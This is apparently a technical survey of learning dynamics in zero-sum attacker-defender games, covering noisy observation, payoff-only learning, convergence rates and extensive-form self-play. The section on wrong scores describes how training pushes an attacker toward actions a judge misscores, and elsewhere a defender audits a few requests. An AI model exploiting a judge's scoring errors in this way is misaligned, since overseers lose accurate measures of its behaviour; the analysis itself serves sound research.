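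Smoothed fictitious play still converges to a single point when players see past moves through noise, for any number of actions and even if the amount of noise differs between the two sides. This holds for actual play as well as for the continuous-time equations. A player's tally of reported moves differs from the noise-blurred true frequencies only by an average of random errors. That average shrinks to zero, so the proof for perfect observation still works.

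The formula also separates two effects of noise: it shrinks the payoffs and can add a bonus to some moves. Shrinking the payoffs is equivalent to raising the temperature from τ to τ/(1 − δ), which does little harm if τ is small. In the guarding game, the bonus shifts the defender's strategy. Misreading 20% of guards is equivalent to replacing 40% of the reports with coin tosses. Against a coin-tossing defender, type 1 earns 1 and type 2 earns 0, so noise gives type 1 a bonus of 0.4. In rock-paper-scissors, every move earns zero against a random opponent, so uniform noise adds no bonus and the equilibrium stays the same.

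With two actions, every channel whose two error rates add up to less than one has this form, even if one action is much harder to recognise than the other. With three or more actions, many channels don't have this form.

Suppose that two players play rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, and that each misreads the other's move 20% of the time as the move that beats it (rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock). Each player then values a win at 0.8, a tie at −0.2 and a loss at −0.6. The two players' values add up to 0.2 for a round with a winner and −0.4 for a tie, so they behave as if they had a common interest in avoiding ties. As in Shapley's game, a shared interest of this kind can stop play from converging. Hofbauer and Hopkins's formula for motion near an equilibrium shows that frequencies starting close to uniform play spiral away from it if the temperature is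 below 0.1. In general, the threshold is half the error rate, so even rare misreadings of this kind make uniform play unstable if the temperature is low enough.

The direction of the errors also matters. If the attacker misreads each move as the one that beats it and the defender misreads each move as the one it beats, the distortions cancel, so the effective game is zero-sum and play converges. A developer couldn't tell from the error rates alone whether the distortions cancel.

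Players who know their channels can correct for the noise. The channel in the rock-paper-scissors example has an inverse, and players who apply it recover the true frequencies in the long run. The convergence theorem then applies as if there were no noise.

### What a player needs to be able to see

An inverse is more than a player needs. The attacker doesn't have to know the defender's frequencies y, only its own expected payoffs Ay. It sees the report frequencies Cy. It can therefore recover its payoffs if there is some matrix W with

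A = WC

since then W(Cy) = Ay. In the language of linear algebra, the rows of the payoff matrix must lie in the row space of the channel. The defender needs the same condition with its own payoffs and channel. For softmax it is enough that the differences between rows satisfy the condition, because adding the same amount to all of a player's expected payoffs does not affect its choices.

Suppose the guarding game gains a third attack, which earns 2 against guard 1 and 0 against guard 2, and the defender's monitor can't distinguish it from type 2. The defender can't recover the frequencies of the three attacks. But against either of the two attacks it confuses, the defender loses 2 points more with guard 1 than with guard 2, so it can still calculate which guard is better and by how much. It plays exactly as it would if it saw every attack perfectly, though it doesn't know how much it is losing.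 If the third attack instead earned −1 against guard 1 and 1 against guard 2, a defender that confused it with type 2 couldn't reliably tell which guard is better.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem partial monitoring. A learner faces an opponent over many rounds, knows the tables of losses and signals, and sees a signal after each round but not its own loss. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed a classification of all such games with finitely many actions by how slowly the learner's regret can grow against the worst opponent.

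| Class | What the signals allow | Total regret after t rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No information needed, because one action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare two rival actions using only those two or blends of them | √t |
| Hard | The learner must sometimes take a third action to compare them | t^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | The learner cannot compare some rival actions at all | proportional to t |

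Two actions are "rivals", or neighbours, if a small change in the opponent's mix can switch the best choice from one to the other. The condition that separates hard games from hopeless ones is essentially the row-space condition for differences. It requires that some weighting of the signals, collected across all the learner's actions, average out to the difference in loss between the two rivals. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed an extra logarithmic factor from the original √t rate for easy games.

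Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the classes with a spam filter. The filter loses 1 point for a wrong label and gets no feedback on whether a label was right. It can also answer "don't know", which loses c points but reveals the truth. If c is more than 1/2, one of the two labels always has a lower expected loss than "don't know", so the filter can get information only by taking an extra loss, and the game is hard. If c is above zero but no more than 1/2, "don't know" is a sensible answer whenever spam and legitimate mail are about equally common, which is when the filter most needs information, and the game is easy. Without the "don't know" option, the game is hopeless. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) gives a similar example with language models. A system that uses a weak model's answer gets no feedback on whether it was correct, but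 can query a stronger model to check. A defender that allows most requests through and audits a few is in much the same position.

These rates carry over to self-play, since low regret on both sides means a small Nash gap for the average strategies. That gap would shrink as 1/√t if both sides faced easy games and as t^(−1/3) if both faced hard ones. However, the classification assumes an opponent that fixes its whole sequence of moves in advance, which a learning opponent does not do. The learning algorithms also differ from smoothed fictitious play, and their bounds concern the average iterate. When players see their opponent's actions exactly, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (2026) achieves a stronger result, the t^(−1/2) rate for the last iterate.

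### When wrong beliefs survive

If the signals leave something undetermined, learning can settle on false beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes outcomes in which each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about situations that never arise. The original concept assumes that players see how each round ended, as *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) explains. If both players move at once and see the outcome, they have nothing left to be wrong about, and any point where learning settles should be a Nash equilibrium. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) extends the idea to players who see only private signals, whose beliefs then only have to predict the right signal frequencies.

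In the guarding game, an attacker with a 50% error rate gets the same reports whatever the defender does, so the reports are consistent with any belief about the defender. If the attacker believes that guard 1 is rare, it always plays type 1, and the defender always guards 1. If it believes that guard 1 is very common, it always plays type 2, and the defender always guards 2, with a worst-case loss of 3. Both are self-confirming equilibria if the attacker learns nothing from its own payoffs. An attacker that knew the defender's payoffs, and knew that the defender could see every attack, might work out that the defender would respond to constant type 1 attacks with guard 1. Fudenberg and Kamada include this sort of reasoning in their equilibrium concept, but smoothed fictitious play does not.

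The attacker that ignores a 20% error rate receives enough information to work out what the defender is doing, but interprets it with a false model. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for players like this. Each player best-responds to the belief that best fits its observations among those its model allows, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The paper shows that if the behaviour of such players converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. In the low-temperature limit, the resting point at q = 7/9 is such an equilibrium. The attacker believes that the defender guards 1 two thirds of the time, which matches its reports exactly, so more reports will not correct the belief.

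Smoothing makes players keep trying every action, which can correct a false belief about something they would otherwise never observe. But Esponda and Pouzo point out that a player with a false model can stay wrong however much it experiments. The attacker in the guarding game already tries both attacks all the time, but it misinterprets what it sees after each.

### Filtered fictitious play

*Filtered Fictitious Play for Perturbed Observation Potential Games and Decentralised POMDPs* (Chapman, Williamson and Jennings, 2012) reports a similar problem with ordinary fictitious play in games of cooperation. It studies potential games, where any change that benefits one player also raises a quantity common to all players. Each player sees another's action correctly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sees a different action at random.

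Chapman and colleagues give an example in which two drones track a target. One should fly above it, earning 1 point, while the other takes a secondary position and earns nothing. If both fly above the target, they collide and lose 4 points each, so flying above is worthwhile only if the other drone does so less than 20% of the time. When ε exceeds 0.2, each drone observes the other above the target more often than that, even if the other never goes there. Both drones therefore settle in the secondary position, which is always the better choice in the effective game. Chapman and colleagues describe this as a failure to converge, but play does converge, though not to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

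By the same reasoning, ordinary fictitious play with N players can settle at a pure equilibrium only if each player's action remains a best response when the others appear to follow the equilibrium with probability (1 − ε)^(N − 1). Equilibria that require a higher probability are no longer resting points.

A player can correct for the noise by filtering each report through Bayes' rule before adding it to the tally. The player takes its current belief as the prior, calculates how likely each true action is given the report, and moves its belief toward those probabilities. Chapman and colleagues prove that if the players know the noise process, filtered play converges to a strict equilibrium, where every player has a unique best response, in any game where ordinary fictitious play would do so without noise. In simulations of the drone game, ordinary play reached an equilibrium in more than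 96% of runs at low noise, but its success rate fell quickly to zero once ε reached 0.2. The success rate of filtered play stayed high until ε was about 0.4. Averaged over the noise levels tested, ordinary play succeeded in 41% of runs and filtered play in 82%.

However, a strict equilibrium is always a pair of fixed choices, while attackers and defenders usually need to mix. Chapman and colleagues leave mixed equilibria open and doubt that the filter is enough to reach them. Against an opponent with a fixed mix, a defender who already believes the right frequencies will, on average, keep believing them. Suppose type 1 makes up a third of attacks and the error rate is 20%. A report of type 1 then raises the filtered probability from 1/3 to 2/3, and a report of type 2 lowers it to 1/9. Since 40% of reports are of type 1, the average stays at 1/3. This does not prove that two filtering players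 will converge while both are still learning. For zero-sum games, inverting the channel is the safer correction, because it leads back to the game for which Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence.

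## Can the two sides converge when neither sees the other's moves?

The attacker that misread a fifth of the guards went wrong because it trusted its reports. Its type 2 attacks were earning more on average than its type 1 attacks. If it had ignored the reports and compared its average payoffs, it would have shifted toward type 2, and the defender would have had to guard against type 1 less.

In a finite zero-sum game, two players who see only their own payoffs, and not each other's moves, can still converge to the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). They need many more rounds than players who see each other's moves, and some of those extra rounds are unavoidable.

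### Payoffs in place of moves

To compute a smoothed best response, a player needs each action's expected payoff against the opponent's current mix. In smoothed fictitious play, it calculates these payoffs from the payoff table and a tally of the opponent's past moves. A player with neither the table nor the tally can estimate them by trying each action repeatedly and averaging the results. If the defender guards 1 two thirds of the time, a type 1 attack earns −1 in two rounds out of three and 3 in the other, which averages 1/3. The attacker can learn this average from its own payoffs, without seeing which guard the defender chose.

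There are two complications. The opponent is learning too, so old payoffs go out of date. And each round tells a player only about the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rarely used actions lag behind the rest. Leslie and Collins (2005) solved the second problem by correcting the step size. Let q(a) be the player's estimate for action a, π(a) the probability with which it plays a, and r the payoff it receives. After playing a, it sets

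new q(a) = q(a) + α(r − q(a)) / π(a)

and leaves its other estimates alone. Suppose α is 0.1 and the attacker plays type 1 with probability 0.2. Each type 1 attack moves the type 1 estimate half of the way to the latest payoff, while each type 2 attack moves the type 2 estimate an eighth of the way. Type 1 gets a quarter as many updates, but each is four times as large, so both estimates move at the same average speed. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

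With the correction, the list of estimates q changes on average by α(Ay − q), where A is the player's payoff table and y is the opponent's current mixed strategy. The expected payoffs in smoothed fictitious play drift in the same way, because they are computed from a tally of the opponent's moves that drifts toward y. So once the initial estimates have faded, a player who sees only payoffs follows the same average motion as one who sees every move. Leslie and Collins proved that in two-player zero-sum games both players' estimates converge, and that their smoothed best responses therefore converge to the QRE. Ozdaglar and colleagues restate this theorem in their survey. Without the correction, the QRE would still be a resting point, but the players would take a different path, which the old proof would not cover.

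### Learning at two speeds

Leslie and Collins's theorem gives no rate. Faizal and colleagues obtained one for a version in which the strategy changes more slowly than the estimates. In each round, each player does three things:

1. It draws an action from its current strategy π and sees its payoff.
2. It updates its estimate for that action with the corrected step above.
3. It moves π a fraction β of the way toward the smoothed best response to its estimates.

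The third step deals with payoff estimates going out of date. If both strategies change slowly, each player can update its estimates before the other's strategy has changed much. In the proof, β is a small fixed multiple of α, less than 1/48,000 for payoffs between −1 and 1, two actions and a temperature of 0.1.

The main difficulty is the division by π(a). If the attacker plays type 1 with probability 0.01 and α is 0.1, a single type 1 attack moves the estimate by ten times its distance from the latest payoff. An estimate of 1 followed by a payoff of 3 becomes 21, even though no payoff in the game exceeds 3. The step size must therefore be small compared with the lowest probability that any action reaches, and softmax probabilities can be tiny. With two actions, the earlier bound on the Nash gap of a QRE requires a temperature of 0.072 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. At that temperature,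 an action whose estimated payoff is two points lower than the other's gets a probability of about 10⁻¹².

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, had analysed a similar algorithm without Leslie and Collins's correction. They show that after K rounds the expected Nash gap is at most

C/K + 2τ ln(n)

where n is the larger number of actions. For a fixed temperature this is fast, since halving the first term takes only twice as many rounds. But C depends on the lowest softmax probability, so it grows exponentially as the temperature falls. The second term shrinks only if the temperature does. To bring the whole Nash gap below ε, the bound therefore requires a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε. Mixing some uniformly random play into each strategy would avoid this, at the price of changing the learning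 rule.

Faizal and colleagues avoid it without added exploration. They start both players at uniform play and use the fact that π moves slowly. In one round, no action's probability can fall by more than a factor of 1 − β, so the run can end before any probability becomes very small. For a target gap of 0.1 with two actions, every action keeps a probability of at least a few in a thousand. The resulting bound on the number of rounds is of order

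(1/ε)^(8+ν)

where ν can be any positive number, although the constants grow as ν approaches zero. The eight powers come from the size of β. The temperature has to shrink in proportion to ε, and the permitted ratio between the two speeds shrinks with the cube of the temperature. That ratio enters β squared, which accounts for six powers. The lowest probability contributes about one more, and the target gap itself contributes the last.

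This guarantee applies to the last iterate and is polynomial, but it is extremely weak. Halving the gap multiplies the bound by more than 256, and the bound also grows with the tenth power of the number of actions. Actual learning may be much faster, since the bound is only an upper limit.

Chen and colleagues also show that a player using their algorithm against an opponent whose strategy is fixed finds an approximate best response at the same 1/K rate, with an error from smoothing. An attacker can therefore learn to exploit a defender with a fixed strategy without seeing any of its moves.

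### Why a good opponent is hard to learn from

Some of the slowness comes from missing information, not from the algorithm. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how fast the last iterate can converge when a player cannot see its opponent's actions and does not know the payoff table. Their proof uses a pair of two-by-two games, whose payoffs are given here as the probability that an attack succeeds.

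| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 2/3 − s | 1/3 + s |
| Defence 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose s is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the defender doesn't know which. In both games, the attacker's only optimal strategy is to play A and B equally often, and the value is 1/2. The defender's optimal strategy is to use defence 1 with probability 0.59 if s is 0.05, and with probability 0.43 if s is −0.05. If s is 0.05 but the defender plays the strategy for −0.05, its worst-case loss is 0.54.

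To tell the games apart, the defender has to learn from its results. If the attacker plays A with probability 1/2 + d, defence 1 fails with probability

1/2 + d/3 − 2ds

and defence 2 fails with probability 1/2 − d/3. The unknown s appears only multiplied by d. When the attacker plays optimally, d is zero and both defences fail exactly half the time in both games, so the defender can learn nothing, however long it plays. When the attacker is merely close to optimal, with d = 0.01, the failure rate of defence 1 differs between the games by 0.002. Detecting a difference that small, at two standard errors, takes about 250,000 uses of defence 1. Against an attacker that always plays A, it takes about 100.

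A defender that sees the attacks doesn't have this problem. It can measure the success rate of attack A against defence 1 separately, and that rate differs by 0.1 between the games whatever the attacker's mix. About 100 uses of defence 1 are again enough, even if the attacker is already at equilibrium.

The same reasoning shows that, in general, the Nash gap cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds. For the gap to reach order f, the defender must detect values of s as small as f. The attacker must also be near its own equilibrium, which keeps d at roughly order f for most of the run. The evidence in each round is then a shift of order f² in a failure rate, and detecting that shift takes order 1/f⁴ rounds.

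This limit applies if occasional large gaps count heavily, as in the root-mean-square gap. If only the mean gap matters, the attacker can play far from equilibrium in a fraction f of the rounds. The defender sees a shift of order f in each of those rounds, so it needs 1/f² of them to detect it. That takes 1/f³ rounds in total, which makes the limit T^(−1/3).

In the proof, only the attacker's actions are hidden, and the attacker already knows its optimal strategy. So hiding one player's actions is enough to slow convergence, and letting the attacker see the defender's actions would not speed it up.

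The limit does not apply to the average iterate, because the players may stay far from equilibrium in individual rounds as long as their average strategies are close to it. Cai, Luo and colleagues note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) that the average iterate's Nash gap equals the two players' total regret divided by the number of rounds, T. Standard algorithms that use only observed payoffs keep regret to order √T, so the gap is of order T^(−1/2).

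The table translates the rates into rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| What players see | What has to be near equilibrium | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and actions | Last iterate | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Payoffs only | Average iterate | T^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Payoffs only | Last iterate, mean gap | T^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Payoffs only | Last iterate, root-mean-square gap | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
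| Payoffs only, with the two-speed algorithm | Last iterate, mean gap | about T^(−1/8), from an upper bound | 10¹⁶ |

The second row suggests a way around the limit for a developer who controls training. The developer could play the average strategy exactly by saving the defender at every stage and picking one saved version at random for each episode. Fiegel and colleagues note that averaging takes little computation when a strategy is a table of probabilities, but that nobody has a clear way to compute the average of strategies held in neural networks. Keeping many saved networks avoids that computation but takes a lot of storage and computing power.

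Seeing the opponent's actions also helps a defender that learns alone against an arbitrary attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, measures how far a player's total payoff over T rounds falls short of T times the value of the game. If the player sees its opponent's actions, Zhang's algorithm keeps this shortfall to order (log T)², with a constant that depends on the game. If the player sees only its payoffs, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below order √T, even across a small fixed set of two-by-two games. After a million rounds, (log T)² is about 190 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants.

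Seeing the opponent's actions is not enough for fast convergence. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* proves that a simple method converges at a rate of only T^(−1/4). This method estimates the payoff table, plays the equilibrium of the estimated game and mixes in some uniform exploration. The faster algorithm in the same paper divides training into stages, each twice as long as the last. It holds the strategies fixed within a stage, estimates the payoff table from the results, then solves the estimated game with a penalty that keeps every action in use. In ten-million-round simulations of two patrol games with dozens of actions on each side, it reached a smaller Nash gap than both the simple method and four algorithms that ignored the opponent's actions.

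### Algorithms that reach the limit

In Fiegel and colleagues' first matching algorithm, both players explore in a small and shrinking share of rounds, using a standard payoff-only method. In the other rounds, they play well by using the average strategies found so far. The algorithm achieves either the T^(−1/3) or the T^(−1/4) rate, depending on how often the players explore. They have to explore in the same rounds, so they share a random seed at the start, which would be awkward for real opponents but easy for a developer training both sides. The method still requires averaging.

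Their second algorithm is closer to smoothed fictitious play. It uses importance-weighted payoffs and pulls each player back toward uniform play, with a strength τ. The equilibrium of the resulting game is exactly the logit QRE at temperature τ. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from that QRE, added over the two players, is at most

2(m + n) / (τ²t)

after t rounds, where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each and τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after 80,000 rounds. So players who see only payoffs can approach a QRE at a fixed temperature reasonably quickly. Approaching a Nash equilibrium is harder because the temperature has to fall, which slows learning. The distance from the QRE is of order 1/(τ√T) and the QRE's own Nash gap is of order τ. The two balance when τ is of order T^(−1/4), which gives the optimal rate. The constants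 are substantial: for two actions each, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square gap of 0.01 only after about 2.5 × 10¹¹ rounds.

This algorithm needs the number of rounds in advance to set τ, and its guarantee at that rate holds only near the end. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. The players need no shared seed, and with high probability the T^(−1/4) bound holds in every round. The method replaces entropy with the log-barrier, a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. With two actions and a small τ, an action that looks one point worse keeps a probability of about τ under the log-barrier, compared with about exp(−1/τ) under softmax. The higher probability keeps the importance-weighted updates from becoming too large. The penalty weakens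 as training goes on, so play approaches a Nash equilibrium rather than a logit QRE.

Cai and colleagues had earlier reached T^(−1/5) with a different method. They take an algorithm whose average iterate converges and have each player play the running average. The algorithm still requires the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's latest unaveraged strategy. Since expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can recover these after stage t by taking t times the payoffs against the current average and subtracting t − 1 times the payoffs against the previous one. This multiplies any estimation error by about t, so each stage has to be longer than the last.

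*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to players who choose from a continuous convex set, such as all the ways of dividing a budget. Stage t lasts about t³ rounds, so t stages take about t⁴ rounds. The gap is of order 1/t after t stages, and therefore of order T^(−1/4) after T rounds. This result is not directly comparable with the others because it assumes that each player sees the exact expected payoff of its chosen strategy, whereas in the other papers each player sees the payoff of one randomly drawn action.

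### When the score is wrong

Players who learn only from payoffs depend entirely on the payoffs being right on average. In self-play between language models, these payoffs usually come from a judge.

Random errors that average to zero only slow learning down, and Fiegel and colleagues' bounds already allow for them. Suppose a judge in the guarding game adds noise with a standard deviation of one point, and the attacker plays its equilibrium mix. The defender then needs about twice as many rounds to estimate the payoff of guard 1 with the same accuracy, and about 28% more for guard 2, whose payoffs vary more even without the noise.

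If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and gets one in ten wrong, whatever the attack and defence, the measured success rate is 0.1 + 0.8 times the true rate. These errors are nearly as harmless as zero-mean errors, because their only effect on a softmax player is to raise the temperature by a quarter.

Errors that depend on the actions are more serious. If both sides receive the same wrong scores, the game is still zero-sum, so the players still converge, but to an equilibrium of the game defined by those scores. Suppose the judge scores the worst case in the guarding game, a type 1 attack against guard 2, as 2 points instead of 3. At a temperature close to zero, the defender settles on guarding 1 with probability 3/5, and further training only brings it closer to that wrong strategy. By the judge's scores, the average loss is 0.2, but the true worst-case loss is 0.6, nearly twice the 1/3 that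 the defender could have achieved.

Zhang uses the fact that if no entry in a payoff table is wrong by more than ε, the value of the game is wrong by at most ε. A defender that is optimal for the judge's table therefore has a true worst-case loss at most 2ε above the best possible. However, ε is the judge's largest error on any pair of actions, which can be large even when the judge is accurate on average.

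Training also pushes the attacker towards scoring errors that favour it. Suppose it has a third attack that always fails, earning −1 against either guard, but the judge mistakes it for a success and scores it 2. At a low temperature, the attacker uses this attack almost all the time. Both guards score equally badly against it, so the defender chooses between them at random. The defender therefore doesn't learn to handle the two dangerous attacks, and its true worst-case loss is 1.

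The two sides may not converge if they receive different scores. Using a separate judge for each side doesn't prevent convergence if the judges agree on average for every pair of actions. An extra penalty that depends only on a player's own action doesn't prevent it either, as the theorem for observed moves showed, but it can make the defender worse. If the attacker is penalized half a point for every type 1 attack, the defender guards against type 1 only 58% of the time in the low-temperature limit. The defender's worst-case loss against an attacker without the penalty is then 2/3.

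When Chen and colleagues extend their algorithm to games that move between several states, each player keeps its own estimate of what future states are worth. These estimates need not add up to zero while the players are learning. The mismatch fades as the estimates improve, but the bound on the number of rounds rises from order 1/ε to order 1/ε², leaving aside the error from smoothing in both cases.

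A permanent mismatch can prevent convergence. One example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, where the scoring rule deducts 0.3 from both players for a tie. Both players then want to avoid ties, much as in Shapley's game. By the same calculation as for misread moves, play that starts close to uniform spirals away from it when the temperature is below 0.1, a third of the penalty. Play spirals in the same way when players learn from payoffs with Leslie and Collins's correction, because their estimates follow the same average motion. If a tie instead transferred 0.3 from one player to the other, the game would be zero-sum and play would converge.

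## Does the guarantee survive when moves are hidden within an episode?

So far, each round has been a single simultaneous choice. An attacker-defender episode can instead run for many steps, and each side may have to act without knowing what the other has done. The convergence theorem still applies if the episode is finite and the players remember what they have seen and done. But it treats every complete plan for an episode as one action, and there are usually far too many plans to list. Several newer methods avoid listing them, and some of these methods have proofs.

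### A two-step guarding game

Suppose a type 1 attack is so conspicuous that it ends the episode, while a type 2 attack lets the attacker attack once more. The defender picks a guard at the start and keeps it throughout the episode. The attacker learns which guard it faced only when the episode ends and it receives the sum of its payoffs.

An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. At the second attack, the attacker's information set contains two situations, one with guard 1 in place and one with guard 2. Its strategy has to use the same probabilities in both. A plan specifies a move for every information set that a player might reach, so the attacker has three plans:

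| | Defender guards 1 | Defender guards 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Type 2, then type 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Type 2, then type 2 | 2 | −2 |

At the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker always opens with type 2 and follows it with type 1 two thirds of the time, which earns it 2/3 per episode. If the attacker could see the guard, it could also play "type 2, then whichever attack beats the guard", which earns 2 in both columns. Hiding the guard therefore reduces the defender's loss by 4/3 per episode.

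Hidden information only determines which plans are in the table, which is still an ordinary zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If both players apply smoothed fictitious play to its rows and columns, they converge to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), just as in the one-step game.

Perfect recall means that a player never forgets what it has seen or done. Such a player can either draw a whole plan at random before the episode or randomise at each information set as it gets there. Any strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other by Kuhn's theorem, which *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) restates. Without perfect recall, an equivalent may not exist. If the attacker forgets whether it has already attacked, it can guarantee 5/9 per episode by playing type 1 with probability 1/3 whenever it moves. If it had to draw a plan in advance, its only plans would be always playing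 type 1 and always playing type 2, and it could guarantee only 1/2.

The theorem also requires each player to see which plan the other used. In the two-step game, a transcript of the episode is enough. In a longer game, a transcript shows how the defender answered the attacks that came, but not how it would have answered others. Smoothed play eventually reaches every information set, so a player could fill the gaps from other episodes. However, the theorem does not cover beliefs formed this way.

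### How fast the table grows

Suppose both players choose one of two moves at every step and see each other's earlier moves. The table below counts one player's information sets and plans. Plans that differ only in situations the player's own moves rule out count as one.

| Steps | Information sets | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 5 | 341 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 349,525 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

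A computer can easily store probabilities for 349,525 information sets, but not for 10³⁰⁸ plans.

The number of plans also affects how close a QRE is to a Nash equilibrium. The bound on the Nash gap, 2τ ln(n), grows only logarithmically with the number of plans, n, but with ten steps it is still about 1,400τ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 therefore requires a temperature, τ, of about 0.00007.

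### Smoothing plans and smoothing decisions

Smoothed fictitious play on the payoff table leads to a normal-form QRE, in which each player applies softmax to whole plans. McKelvey and Palfrey's version for games with several steps is the agent QRE, in which a player applies softmax separately at each information set, as if a different agent made each decision. The two generally differ, as Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*.

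One reason is that softmax over plans favours moves that keep more options open. Two of the attacker's three plans open with type 2, so at a very high temperature it opens with type 2 two thirds of the time. In the agent QRE, the first decision is between two moves, and at a very high temperature each gets probability 1/2. The difference remains at τ = 1:

| | Opens with type 1 | Guard 1 | Defender's worst-case loss |
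|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form QRE | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Agent QRE | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The normal-form QRE also depends on how the modeller writes the table. Strictly, a plan that opens with type 1 should also include the attacker's choice at a second attack, even though no second attack would follow. Listing a separate plan for each of the two choices would give type 1 two rows and therefore more probability.

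The other reason is that softmax over plans barely penalizes mistakes in rare situations. Suppose a request turns up by chance in 1% of episodes, and the wrong response to it lowers the defender's payoff by 3 points. A plan with the wrong response is then only 0.03 points worse on average. At τ = 0.1, the defender in a normal-form QRE gives the wrong response 43% of the time. In an agent QRE, the defender weighs the full 3 points once the request has arrived, and almost never gets it wrong. The normal-form defender's mistake has little effect on its average payoff while the request stays rare, but would lower it much more if the request became common after deployment.

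The convergence theorem covers only the normal-form QRE, because its proof relies on there being exactly two players with opposite payoffs. If each information set had its own agent, the game would have more than two players.

### Fictitious play without the table

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to run ordinary fictitious play without listing plans. Each player computes a best response by working through the game tree, then mixes it into its average strategy. The time and memory required grow in proportion to the size of the game, whereas the table of plans grows exponentially.

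The average has to weight each strategy by how often it reaches the decision being averaged. Suppose an attacker in the two-step game has used strategies A and B equally often. A opens with type 1 in 90% of episodes and always uses type 1 for a second attack. B opens with type 1 in 10% of episodes and always uses type 2 for a second attack. A simple average would use type 1 for half of all second attacks. But A reaches a second attack in only 10% of its episodes, while B does so in 90%, so type 1 made up only 10% of the second attacks.

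In general, to mix strategies π₁ and π₂ with weights λ₁ and λ₂, the player sets the probability of action a at information set s in proportion to

λ₁ x₁(s) π₁(s, a) + λ₂ x₂(s) π₂(s, a)

where x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that the player's own earlier choices under each strategy lead to s. With this weighting, the average strategy produces the same play as the corresponding mixture of plans. The method therefore inherits fictitious play's guarantee for the average iterate.

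The proof also allows approximate best responses because it uses a 2006 theorem by Leslie and Collins, according to *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023). The theorem shows that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games if the errors in those responses vanish over time. A smoothed best response at temperature τ falls short of the exact one by at most τ ln(n), so this theorem, unlike Hofbauer and Sandholm's, covers smoothed players whose temperature falls to zero.

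Neural fictitious self-play learns the best response and the average strategy instead of calculating them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) gives each player two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other approximates the player's average strategy by learning to imitate its past best responses, which is a practical way to average strategies held in neural networks. Each player uses its best response in a share η of episodes and its average strategy in the rest. In the main experiments on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, η was 10%.

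In Leduc, the method reached an exploitability (the amount best-responding opponents can win) of 0.06. The exact method typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach the same level. Much depends on the averaging, since training diverged when the imitation network learned only from recent play, and progress stalled when η was 0.5. Heinrich and Silver do not prove that the neural version converges, and the 2006 theorem would apply only if the networks' errors shrank toward zero.

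### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues' method, magnetic mirror descent, aims directly at a QRE and needs no averaging. At every step, each player chooses the new strategy π that maximises

expected payoff − τ KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here πₜ is the current strategy, ρ is a fixed strategy called the magnet, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first penalty pulls the player's strategy toward the magnet. If the magnet is uniform play, it has the same effect as an entropy bonus with temperature τ. The second penalty keeps each step small, and η (unrelated to the η in neural fictitious self-play) sets the step size.

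With a uniform magnet, the new probability of action a is proportional to

[πₜ(a) exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + ητ))

where q(a) is the expected payoff of a against the opponent's current strategy. The strategy stops changing when π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/τ), which is the smoothed best response. In the one-step guarding game, if both players start with fair coins and use τ = 1 and η = 1/9, the first step raises the attacker's probability of type 1 from 0.5 to 0.525. The smoothed best response would be 0.73.

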